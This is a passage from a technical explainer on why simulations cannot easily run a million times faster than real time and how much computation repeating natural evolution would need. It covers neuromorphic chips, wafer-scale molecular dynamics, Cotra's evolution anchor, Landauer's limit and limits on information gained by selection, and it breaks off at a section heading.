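An evolutionary experiment with simulated bees shows how small the unaccelerated share of the work must be. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024), Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues used BrainScaleS-2, a chip whose artificial neurons work 1,000 times faster than biological ones. Each virtual bee flew away from its nest at random for 50 simulated seconds and then had to find its way home. The experiment ran for 320 generations of 15 bees, which made 4,800 flights of 200 simulated seconds each. These flights would have taken 960,000 seconds, or 11 days, in real time, but took 960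 seconds on the chip.

The whole experiment lasted 32 minutes, however, twice as long as the flights. The other 16 minutes went into work around them, which included loading settings onto the chip and reading out results. If the flights had run in real time with the same overhead, they would have made up 99.9 per cent of the total, so p is 0.999 and n is 1,000:

1 / (0.001 + 0.999/1,000) ≈ 500

Overhead halved the benefit of the fast chip, though it would have been too small to notice in an 11-day experiment. Even infinitely fast neurons would have raised the overall speed-up only to about 1,000-fold.

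Adding processors would have helped less than using fast neurons. Schreiber and colleagues calculate that a real-time system would still have needed 17.8 hours for the 320 generations, even if it flew all 15 bees at once.

### The budget for a million-fold speed-up

At an S of one million, each step of 0.01 simulated seconds must finish in 10 nanoseconds, which is 30 cycles of a 3 GHz processor. Light travels 3 metres in that time, and signals in cables and circuits are slower.

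If each step took 10 nanoseconds, a single fetch from main memory would take as long as ten steps. A message between neighbouring chips of Anton 3 would take as long as more than five steps, and one over InfiniBand as long as about 100. The state of the world would therefore have to stay within a small part of one chip. On the second-generation Wafer-Scale Engine, a message moves from one core to the next in one cycle, and the speeds that Perez and colleagues report imply a clock of about 850 MHz. At that rate, a message could pass eight cores in 10 nanoseconds, on a chip that is about 920 cores wide.

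The agent's computation also has to fit into the available time. If the agent acts 50 times per simulated second, it has 20 nanoseconds for each decision. Each layer of a neural network needs the previous layer's output, so a ten-layer network would have two nanoseconds per layer, or about six clock cycles. Large language models take milliseconds or more to produce a word, which is far too slow.

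Very simple worlds might come close to the budget of 10 nanoseconds per step. A cart-pole's state consists of four numbers, and updating them takes a few dozen arithmetic operations, which a single fast core could perform in tens of nanoseconds. But simulating the humanoid robot that Al-Hafez and colleagues tested took an ordinary processor about 220,000 nanoseconds per physics step, 22,000 times the budget.

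### The fastest single worlds

One of the highest recorded speeds for a single world in robot simulation comes from a simulator that leaves out most of the physics. *NeoPhysIx* (Fischer and Ihme, 2024) describes the program, which runs on one thread of an ordinary processor and takes steps of 0.01 seconds. It treats the whole robot as a single rigid body and sets the joint angles directly, usually every 0.08 seconds, instead of calculating them from motor forces. It detects contact only between a set of points on the robot and a map of ground heights with 10-centimetre resolution, and robots cannot collide with one another.

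Fischer and Ihme report a speed of 2,235 times real time for a four-legged robot with eight joints, compared with 264 times for an earlier project that simulated the same model in Nvidia's PhysX. They then evolved small programs to control a six-legged robot with 18 joints. Each generation had 100 programs, each of which controlled the robot for two simulated minutes. The 50 whose robots walked furthest survived into the next generation, along with mutated copies. After 1,364 generations, the robot walked sideways in a gait that nobody had designed. The run covered 189 simulated days in about nine hours, including the time for running the control programs and for selection, so S was about 504. Fischer and Ihme also mention a peak of one million steps per second, which would correspond to an S of 10,000, about 20 times that of the evolutionary run.

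The highest step rates come from molecular dynamics. Perez and colleagues simulated 200,000 atoms of the metal tantalum on a Wafer-Scale Engine at 1.144 million steps per second, the fastest rate on any machine at the time. Anton 3 had reached 980,000 steps per second with 24,000 atoms. Each step covers only a femtosecond, so the Wafer-Scale Engine simulates about a tenth of a millisecond per day and would take almost 28 years to simulate one second.

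These experiments also show that the returns from extra cores diminish quickly. With one core per atom, the tantalum simulation ran 700,000 steps per second. Using four cores per atom raised this by only 63 per cent, and using five slowed it again.

The BrainScaleS chips model each neuron with a small electrical circuit whose voltage follows the same equation as the neuron's, so they don't need to calculate that voltage in time steps. The circuit charges and discharges much faster than a cell membrane, by a factor fixed when the chip is designed. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) gives a factor of 10,000 for the first generation. The later BrainScaleS-2 has a factor of 1,000, regardless of network size, according to *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

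| System | Simulated world | Time step | Steps per second | Single-world speed-up (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoPhysIx, fastest robot | Four-legged robot | 0.01 s | 223,500 | 2,235 |
| NeoPhysIx, evolutionary run | Six-legged robot | 0.01 s | 50,400 | 504 |
| Wafer-Scale Engine 2 | 200,000 metal atoms | 10⁻¹⁵ s | 1,144,000 | 0.000000001 |
| Anton 3 | 24,000 atoms | about 10⁻¹⁵ s | 980,000 | 0.000000001 |
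| BrainScaleS-2 | Bee with 18 circuit neurons | 0.1 s (body and surroundings) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| BrainScaleS, first generation | Neurons only | none | none | 10,000 |

Even a hypothetical machine that combined the best values in the table, with robot steps of 0.01 seconds at the rate of the tantalum simulation, would reach an S of about 11,400, roughly a hundredth of the one million target.

Fast neurons are not enough, because the body and its surroundings must keep up with them. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) describes three set-ups in which both agent and environment ran faster than their biological models. In the bee experiment, a small digital processor on the same chip simulated everything outside the brain. It could keep up because the bee's world was an empty plane and the bee's body was just a position, a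 heading and a speed. The processor had 100 microseconds, or 10,000 clock cycles, to update these values, whereas at a million-fold speed-up it would have had only 10 cycles.

Within these limits, evolution adjusted 26 connection strengths and reduced the average distance by which a bee missed its nest from 4.9 to 1.0 per cent of the outward journey. But the prototype chip had only 32 neurons, and the full-scale version has 512. A large brain would spread over many chips, and the delays between them would become a problem again. A delay of one microsecond equals a millisecond of simulated time at S = 1,000, which is tolerable, but a full second at S = 1,000,000.

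### Learned worlds and simulated brains

Developers can train a neural network on video to predict what an agent will see after each action, instead of programming the physics. This network, called a learned world model, can produce rich scenes that would be hard to program, but it runs at about the speed of the real world.

Its makers usually report frames per second, which mixes up throughput and latency much as simulator benchmarks do. *FastFrames* (2026) gives the example of a model that takes one second to produce a 30-frame clip. The model reaches 30 frames per second, but a player waits a full second to see the effect of pressing a key. FastFrames aims for less than 50 milliseconds per frame.

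The clearest figures for S come from *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026). Its model has five billion weights and runs on one Nvidia B200, a data-centre GPU. It takes about 70 milliseconds to generate two frames, which cover 100 milliseconds of play, so S is about 1.4. If the weights stay in the GPU's main memory, reading them once takes about 0.6 milliseconds, even at one byte per weight. That would limit S to about 160, far below a million, even if the rest of the calculation took no time.

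Models for desktop computers face similar limits. *ABot-World-0* (2026) reaches up to 16 frames per second on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card, but 1.2 seconds pass between an action and the first frame that reflects it. An agent that acted 16 times per simulated second and waited to see each result would run at about a twentieth of real-time speed. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) uses ordinary program code to move simple blocks and a neural network to turn them into detailed images. On the same card, its latency is about a fifth that of the next-fastest of four comparable systems.

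These models are built for human players, who have no use for a world that runs faster than they can react. A smaller network that predicted a few numbers instead of images could run much faster, but it would still have to make its predictions one after another.

Detailed simulations of brains have grown in size more than in speed. *CerebroSim* (2026) lists a model of the mouse cortex with 9 million neurons, which ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and a human-scale brain model with 86 billion neurons, which ran on 14,012 GPUs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) mentions smaller simulations of a fruit fly brain with about 100,000 neurons and of a worm's nervous system connected to a simulated body. According to *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence*, supercomputers and digital neuromorphic chips generally simulated large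 networks no faster than real time as of 2019. Adding processors has since allowed simulations of larger brains, for the same reason that it allows simulations of more atoms, but it does not by itself make a simulated brain run faster.

### Accelerated civilisations

*The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018) nevertheless describes how a simulated world of artificial agents with general intelligence might keep getting faster. If the agents could do research faster than people outside, they could design better computers, which would run their world faster still. As this cycle repeated, thousands or millions of years of civilisation might pass inside within a very short time outside.

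Spigler estimates the computing power such a society would need by assuming 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) for one human-level agent in real time. The total grows in proportion to the number of agents and to the speed-up, and the environment costs almost nothing:

required FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ × number of agents × S

A computer with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could thus run 100 agents in real time, or 10 agents at ten times real time.

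As a count of operations, this is correct. Ten times the speed does require ten times as many operations per second. But having enough operations per second does not guarantee the speed, because some of them must wait for others. Let W be the number of operations behind one decision, C the computer's power in FLOP/s, and ℓ the waiting time that extra processors cannot remove. If a decision covers Δt simulated seconds, then

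S = Δt / (W/C + ℓ)

Suppose one of Spigler's agents makes 50 decisions per simulated second. Each decision then takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Suppose also that these operations involve 20 rounds of messages between machines, one after another, at one microsecond each. This makes ℓ 20 microseconds, and the speed-up for a single agent is as follows:

| Computing power (FLOP/s) | S by Spigler's rule | S with a 20-microsecond wait |
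|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 91 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10²¹ | 100,000 | 990 |

Spigler's rule works well as long as the calculation takes much longer than the waiting, but it fails once the waiting dominates. In this example, S cannot exceed 1,000, no matter how many processors one adds. The rule also held for decades while rising clock speeds shortened both the calculation and the waiting, and it always holds for the number of agents.

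The 20 microseconds are an assumption, and better hardware could reduce them. A thought may also need few sequential steps, because neurons are slow and do most of their work in parallel. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay on accelerated minds, cites an estimate that transistors switch about 25 million times faster than neurons, but notes that heat and power would limit the speed long before that. No known law of physics rules out a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, but it would need hardware with far shorter delays, and adding more of today's processors would not shorten them.

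Spigler also assumes that simulating the environment takes almost no computation. This is reasonable for agents that mostly think and talk, but not for agents that evolve bodies and handle objects. Spigler's evidence for accelerated worlds is that AI agents can play Atari games at thousands of frames per second on a desktop computer, while people play at 15 to 60. These worlds are very simple, and 1,000 frames per second is only about 17 times the normal speed of a game that runs at 60.

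Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if a computer speeds up a virtual society's agents and their surroundings equally, the agents notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which then appears to slow down. A uniform speed-up therefore leaves the course of evolution unchanged and only produces the result sooner.

Speeding up only the agents or only the world changes the outcome. An accelerated agent in a world running at normal speed has more time to think about each observation. Accelerating only the world has the same effect as slowing the agents down, so they get more information per action but less time to process it. An evolutionary run that sped up the physics more than its agents' brains would probably favour quick reflexes over careful planning.

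Hutter also separates faster societies from larger ones. Using extra computing power to add inhabitants doesn't make any individual faster, though the larger society may produce more inventions per year. The same distinction applies to the hardware. Hutter describes an "inward" explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, and an "outward" one, which turns more and more matter into computers of the same quality. Only the inward kind can keep raising S, because the outward kind adds processors that are ever further apart, so messages between them take longer. *MeshRT* (2026) notes that communication overhead grows with the distance between cores even within one wafer.

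Hutter and Spigler both describe simulated societies that depend on the physical world. In Hutter's scenario, the inhabitants supply blueprints for computers that machines outside must build. Spigler writes that a simulated civilisation will always need the outside world for maintenance, manufacturing and experimental data, which may limit both its speed-up and how fast it can grow. Spigler suggests alternating between fast work inside and tests outside as a partial remedy, and notes that fields such as mathematics and philosophy need little outside data.

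By Amdahl's law, if a research project spends a tenth of its time on physical experiments, speeding up everything else can make it at most ten times faster. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* makes a similar point about a mind that runs 365 times faster than normal, to which a web page that loads in one second would seem to take over six minutes. At a million times normal speed, the page would seem to take 11.6 days. The essay adds that an accelerated mind could work on something else while it waits, or slow itself down.

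An evolutionary run inside a simulator can go through all its generations without any contact with the outside world, whereas every improvement in the speed of Spigler's runaway process depends on new computers from factories that run at ordinary speed.

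## Estimates of the computation needed to repeat natural evolution

Spigler's accelerated society starts with agents that already have general intelligence. Evolution on Earth produced humans from organisms without it, so a sufficiently powerful computer running the same process might produce intelligence again. Several researchers have estimated how much computation that would take. Even at the lowest estimate below, all the AI chips in the world in early 2026 would have to run for about 500 million years.

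### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared artificial intelligence to flight. Long before people built aircraft, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly, and he argued that animal brains likewise show that matter can think. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do this, people probably can too.

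Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument that AI is feasible because evolution produced intelligence. In the first, evolution is only evidence of how hard the problem is. Since a blind process solved it, engineers should be able to solve it too, perhaps by a quite different method. This version needs no estimate of computing power. In the second, engineers run evolutionary search itself, on computers fast enough to match the past billion years of selection within a human timescale, so the argument depends on how much computation the search needs.

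### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom leave most of the history of life out of their estimate. Engineers have electricity, so they don't need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell, and nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals because testing a creature usually takes far more computation than creating it. Its brain has to develop, learn and act before anyone can score it.

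The calculation has four steps:

- **Insects.** About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, they would have 10²⁴ neurons together.
- **Other animals.** Allowing ten times as much for everything from small crustaceans to mammals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly matter here, since fewer than 10⁷ lived at once before agriculture, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.
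- **Time.** A billion years of evolution must fit into a run of one year, so everything has to happen a billion times faster.
- **Cost of a neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each cell into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000, while treating groups of neurons as single units costs 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model.

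The computer's speed must then be

required FLOP/s = 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × (FLOP per neuron per simulated second)

With simple neurons, this comes to 10³⁷ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The top matches their most detailed neuron model, but the model that needs the least computation among those they list would give 10³⁴, a thousand times the bottom of the range. They do not explain the difference. Bostrom repeats the range in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

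The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, a century would bring about 15 tenfold increases, which would take a machine like K only to the bottom of the range.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasts at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation for a different purpose. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. One of six estimates, the evolution anchor, is the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons:

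10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this estimate is a nematode, a tiny worm with about 7,500 connections between its neurons. If each human performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, today's seven billion humans would perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but for most of evolutionary history our ancestors were small and had simple nervous systems.

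Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's rates by the 32 million seconds in a year gives totals that can be compared with Cotra's. For their simple neuron model, the total is 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. A factor of three comes from their longer period, and the other factor of 1,000 comes from the computation per neuron, because Cotra's total works out at one operation per second for each of Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons.

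Nobody knows which estimate of the brain's computation is right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put a human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra uses. If the same factor applied to worms' brains, Cotra's evolution anchor would rise to 10⁴⁶ FLOP or more.

The total also depends on what counts as computation. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) collects estimates based on DNA instead of neurons. In one, Mahoney starts with 10³¹ cells, mostly bacteria, that each copy a million base pairs about every million seconds. Over three billion years, that makes 10⁴⁸ copying operations, or about 10⁵⁰ operations including RNA and protein production. An engineer who wants to evolve brains may not need to repeat any of this, but Cotra concedes that for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more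 computation than simulating their few neurons.

### All the AI chips in the world

The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large. Frontier training runs for language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a larger, unreported run may exist, but it would barely change the comparison.

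The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of 20.2 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the reduced precision common in AI. The combined total is therefore 2 × 10²² FLOP per second, or 6.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year of running continuously at full speed. Real programs usually reach less than half of full speed, so the times in the table are too short.

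| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years on all AI chips of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, bottom of range | 3 × 10³⁸ | 500 million |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 160 billion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 500 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, top of range | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 5 × 10²¹ |

Only the lowest estimate would finish within the present age of the universe.

However, the stock of chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling every year and the electricity supply kept up, then after about 24 years it could perform Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP in a single year.

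### Energy

Chips equivalent to 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At full speed, these chips would perform about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. At this efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 7 × 10²⁸ joules, as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in 12,000 years, so building more of today's chips could not be enough.

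Better chips would need less, down to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each FLOP erases 100 bits, then 10⁴¹ FLOP need at least 3 × 10²² joules, which is about 50 years of humanity's present energy use, or two days of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Physics therefore allows a computer on this planet to do Cotra's calculation, but its chips would have to be up to two million times as efficient as today's.

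Even at Landauer's limit, the computation at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would require as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 160 million years. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

Ege Erdil used Landauer's limit to estimate how much computation nature could have performed with the energy available. Ahuja and Schmidt explain the method in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Erdil starts with an energy supply for Earth of 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, which at Landauer's limit and room temperature is enough for about 10⁴⁵ bit erasures a year. He then reduces this figure because living things use far more energy per erasure than the limit, most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution, and a FLOP takes many erasures. The result is 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or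 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace this theoretical efficiency with that of a human brain, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or a whole human body, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These results are close to Cotra's but don't independently support her estimate, because converting a brain's energy into FLOP requires the same disputed estimate of how much a brain computes. They also warn that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the energy that life used is not an upper limit on the energy needed to simulate it.

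### How long evolution takes in sequence

Shulman and Bostrom fit a billion years of evolution into one year. If the simulated animals live as long as real ones did, even a laboratory with unlimited FLOP and energy would have to run a single world a billion times faster than real time. That is a thousand times the target speed-up of one million, which no existing simulator comes near.

Animals with neurons have been evolving for about 600 million years. If lifetimes stay the same, the time needed to repeat this depends only on S:

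- at S = 1,000,000, it takes 600 years
- at S = 14.3, the speed of each world in the Genesis test, it takes 42 million years

As the formula for T shows, more copies of the world don't help.

Simulating shorter lives would greatly reduce the time needed. If our ancestors averaged one generation a year, that makes 600 million generations. With simulated lives of 20 seconds, each generation would take 1.4 real seconds at S = 14.3, and the whole sequence would take 27 years. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate of 10¹² generations since life began, which would take 44,000 years at the same pace. A 20-second life is also too short to test whether an animal can learn a language, though it is long enough to test whether it can walk.

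This limit is easy to miss in estimates given in FLOP. Cotra mentions it in a footnote about a different estimate, in which a model has to practise tasks that last months or years. Such a model would have to calculate thousands of outputs per second, or its training would take too long. In the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one commenter accepts that even a civilisation with enough computing power in 2090 might need decades to complete the run because of latency. At present values of S it would need far longer, unless it also shortened the simulated lives.

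### Simulating the surroundings

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts only the computation done by neurons. Nobody can calculate what a neuron does without its input, so an evolving animal needs a simulated world, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. Sempere doesn't know how detailed this world must be. The game Minecraft runs on hardware with about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, but simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be beyond any existing supercomputer.

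Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that operating the hardware needed to run Minecraft throughout evolutionary time would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP. But this covers a single game world, which could not hold 10²¹ worms.

A commenter in the forum discussion estimated how much computation would be available to simulate a whole planet. If the brains take 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, the environment can use another 4 × 10²⁴ without raising the total much. Earth's surface is 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-by-10-metre square would get about 10¹² FLOP/s, as much as a good graphics card provides. Sempere replied that the squares can't run independently because animals and objects move between them, and that a simulation that uses less computation on empty regions must still stay consistent.

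Divided among 10²¹ worms, the same budget leaves each about 4,000 operations per second for its body and everything it touches. The commenter acknowledges that giving every worm 10¹¹ FLOP/s of its own would raise the anchor by seven orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁸, but doubts that the worms matter that much and would rather use the budget for ten billion larger creatures.

Tests of robot simulators give a rough idea of how much computation a simulated body needs. In the tests by Al-Hafez and colleagues, an ordinary processor simulated one humanoid at 22.5 times real time. If the processor performed about 10¹⁰ useful operations per second, the humanoid took about 4 × 10⁸ operations per simulated second. This is far less than the 10¹⁵ for a human brain, but 40,000 times as much as for a nematode's brain. A worm has no stiff joints, but it is soft and pushes through wet soil, and soft materials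 are slower to simulate than rigid ones. Sempere's objection is therefore stronger for the tiny animals that make up nearly all of Cotra's total than for large-brained animals.

Cotra anticipated part of the problem. In a passage quoted in the discussion, her report assumes that the environment needs less computation than the model, partly because programs that play video games already use about as much computation as the games do, and a better player would use more. Providing text takes almost no computation. This argument works well for training a language model, but it doesn't address simulating a world full of worms.

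Another approach would be to simulate everything. One blogger, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt review, assumed one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, multiplied by a million to cover the rest of nature, and arrived at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. This is far too low, because molecular dynamics needs about 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second. At one operation per atom per step, the total would be 10⁷⁵ FLOP.

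Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning could need less computation and be more effective. They also consider letting evolving minds control robots in the physical world. This needs no simulation, but evolution would then run in real time (S = 1), and the important developments might take millions of years.

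### Would evolution succeed again?

Every estimate so far assumes that repeating evolution once would be enough to produce human-level intelligence. Human existence may be poor evidence for this. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, everyone who asks how often evolution produces such intelligence lives on a planet where it did. If we live in the second universe, an engineer might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to get one success.

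Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories with more observers like us. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more such observers, so the assumption makes it overwhelmingly likely that we live in one. It also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

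The more cautious self-sampling assumption treats us as a random sample of the observers that exist. All of these observers, in either universe, find that evolution succeeded, so under this assumption our existence alone is no evidence about the odds of success. Shulman and Bostrom do find two other kinds of evidence.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lines of animals develop the same ability, is one source of evidence about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use, as did crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Human observers would find intelligence in their own ancestry however unlikely it was, but they could exist without clever octopuses.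 Octopuses are therefore evidence that complex brains can evolve from simple ones without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the origin of neurons, which the common ancestor already had, and about the last stretch to human-level intelligence, which only one line has completed.

Timing provides the other evidence. Suppose intelligence needs n "hard steps" in a row, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. On Earth they took about 4.5 billion years out of a habitable period of some 5.6 billion. Among planets where intelligence appears at all, the share on which it appears at least this early is

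(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, the probability of completing them as early as we did is about 0.2, so our timing would be unremarkable. For 100 steps, the probability is about three in ten billion. Earth's history therefore probably contains a few hard steps at most.

But the timing cannot show how hard each step was. Robin Hanson, an economist, compares the steps to locks that someone must pick within an hour. People who succeed will have spent about as long on a lock that normally takes a million years as on one that normally takes ten hours. A few extremely hard steps could therefore still mean that repeating evolution requires an impractical amount of computation. Using a model of Hanson's, Erdil puts the correction for this effect at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷, according to Ahuja and Schmidt. Erdil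 also argues that no correction is necessary if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years.

### What engineers could save

An engineer trying to produce intelligence could avoid some of the waste in natural evolution, which had no such goal. Shulman and Bostrom list several forms of waste. Much selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites. Large brains use energy and mature slowly, so a dangerous habitat may favour animals that are less intelligent and live shorter lives. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers could ignore disease, start with ready-made neurons and give the population a series of intelligence tests that slowly get harder.

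Cotra adds that natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than the search needs. Natural selection is also noisy because a well-built animal may die in a flood while a worse one survives. A designed test could measure the desired behaviour directly.

Nobody can reliably add up these savings. Shulman and Bostrom write that the total could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is reduced by 5 orders of magnitude, the remaining computation is two billion times that of the largest known training run. A reduction of 10 orders leaves 20,000 times that run's computation, and a reduction of 25 leaves an amount that one H100 could perform in ten seconds. The last result is absurd, because if it were right someone would already have evolved a mind by accident, but the calculation does not exclude it.

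Cotra cites AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II, as evidence that large reductions in computation are possible. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than our ancestors' brains together performed in one second. But AlphaStar learned mainly through gradients and began by imitating human players, so while it shows that engineers can use far less computation than evolution did by using other methods, it doesn't show that they can reduce the computation needed for evolution itself by as much.

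The savings also affect the length of a run in different ways. Smaller populations reduce the computation but don't shorten the sequence of generations. Shorter lives and skipping whole stages of evolution do both. Stronger selection should reduce the number of generations needed, but there is a limit to how much each generation can improve.

### How much selection can teach a population

Selection adds information to a population's genes. If a breeder compares N variants and keeps the best one, that choice supplies at most

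log₂ N bits

because it picks out one possibility among N. The best of two gives one bit, the best of a thousand about 10, and the best of a million about 20. Take the population of 30,000 short-lived agents whose thousand generations took 23 minutes. If a single winner founded each new generation, selection could contribute at most 15 bits each time, or less than two kilobytes in the whole run. A population a trillion times larger would gain only 40 more bits per generation.

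Robert Worden derived a limit of this kind for animals in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). He concluded that the genetic information expressed in a whole species typically grows by at most a few bits per generation, and the part expressed in one organ, such as the brain, by a small fraction of a bit. By this estimate, the genetic designs of human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most five kilobytes.

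Sexual recombination can raise the limit because a descendant can inherit useful mutations that arose in different animals. Without recombination, two such mutations end up in competing families, and one is lost when its family dies out. The physicist David MacKay analyzed a simple model of this effect in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In the model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation produces twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half lives. MacKay found that the population gains about one bit per generation without recombination, but on the order of √G bits with it.

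Suppose a genome has one million sites and half of them are good. If recombination mixes the sites thoroughly, the number of good sites varies among the offspring with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500

The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection adds about 400 good sites in one generation. Progress slows as the variation shrinks, but the population still reaches 90 per cent good sites after somewhat more than a thousand generations. At one site per generation, it would need about 400,000 generations.

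This advantage assumes that the population is large enough to keep useful variants from dying out, and that each site's effect on fitness doesn't depend on the other sites. In a neural network, the best value of one weight depends on many other weights, so mixing two good networks can produce a bad one. Yampolskiy cites the same problem in evolving programs, where code swapped into another program loses the context that made it work.

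Even at one bit per generation, selection would accumulate 75 megabytes of information over 600 million generations. The whole human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it with no known function. The limit on bits per generation applies only to genetic information. A brain has far more connections than the genome could specify individually, and experience sets many of them during life.

### Upper bounds and forecasts

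Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is at best an upper bound on the computation needed to reproduce human intelligence, since engineers may find a method that needs less. It is a true upper bound only if it covers everything that a repeat of evolution would need, including the computation for bodies, surroundings and repeated attempts. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, and another 10 per cent to the possibility that the requirement is larger than any of the six estimates.

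The Bio Anchors report put the most likely arrival of transformative AI around the 2050s. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this "no longer seems plausible", and discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The earlier dates are compatible with the evolution anchor as an upper bound, since another method could require less computation. But they show that the computation needed to repeat evolution is a poor guide to when AI will arrive by other means.

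A total in FLOP also does not predict what a smaller evolutionary run will achieve. In 2018 Yampolskiy found no case in which evolutionary search had written, from scratch and without human help, a program that would take an experienced programmer an hour to write. One system took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by stray characters, and more than six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Language models now easily write programs that would take a programmer an hour, but they learned from code that people had written.

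Yampolskiy blames both a lack of computing power and the nature of software, in which working programs are rare and a small change to one usually breaks it. More computing power would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. A run far smaller than 10⁴¹ FLOP could make substantial progress if fitness rises in small steps from simple behaviour to intelligence, but otherwise a much larger run could stall at the first point where no small change improves fitness.

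## Experiments that evolve neural networks towards a set score

Whether fitness rises in small steps depends on the task, and experiments have settled this for some tasks. In the simplest experiments, the network's structure, the agent's body and the task stay fixed, and the search changes only the weights to raise a score the experimenter chose. In 2017 this worked for networks with four million weights that played video games. By 2025 researchers were tuning language models with 14 billion weights in much the same way.

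### How the two main methods work

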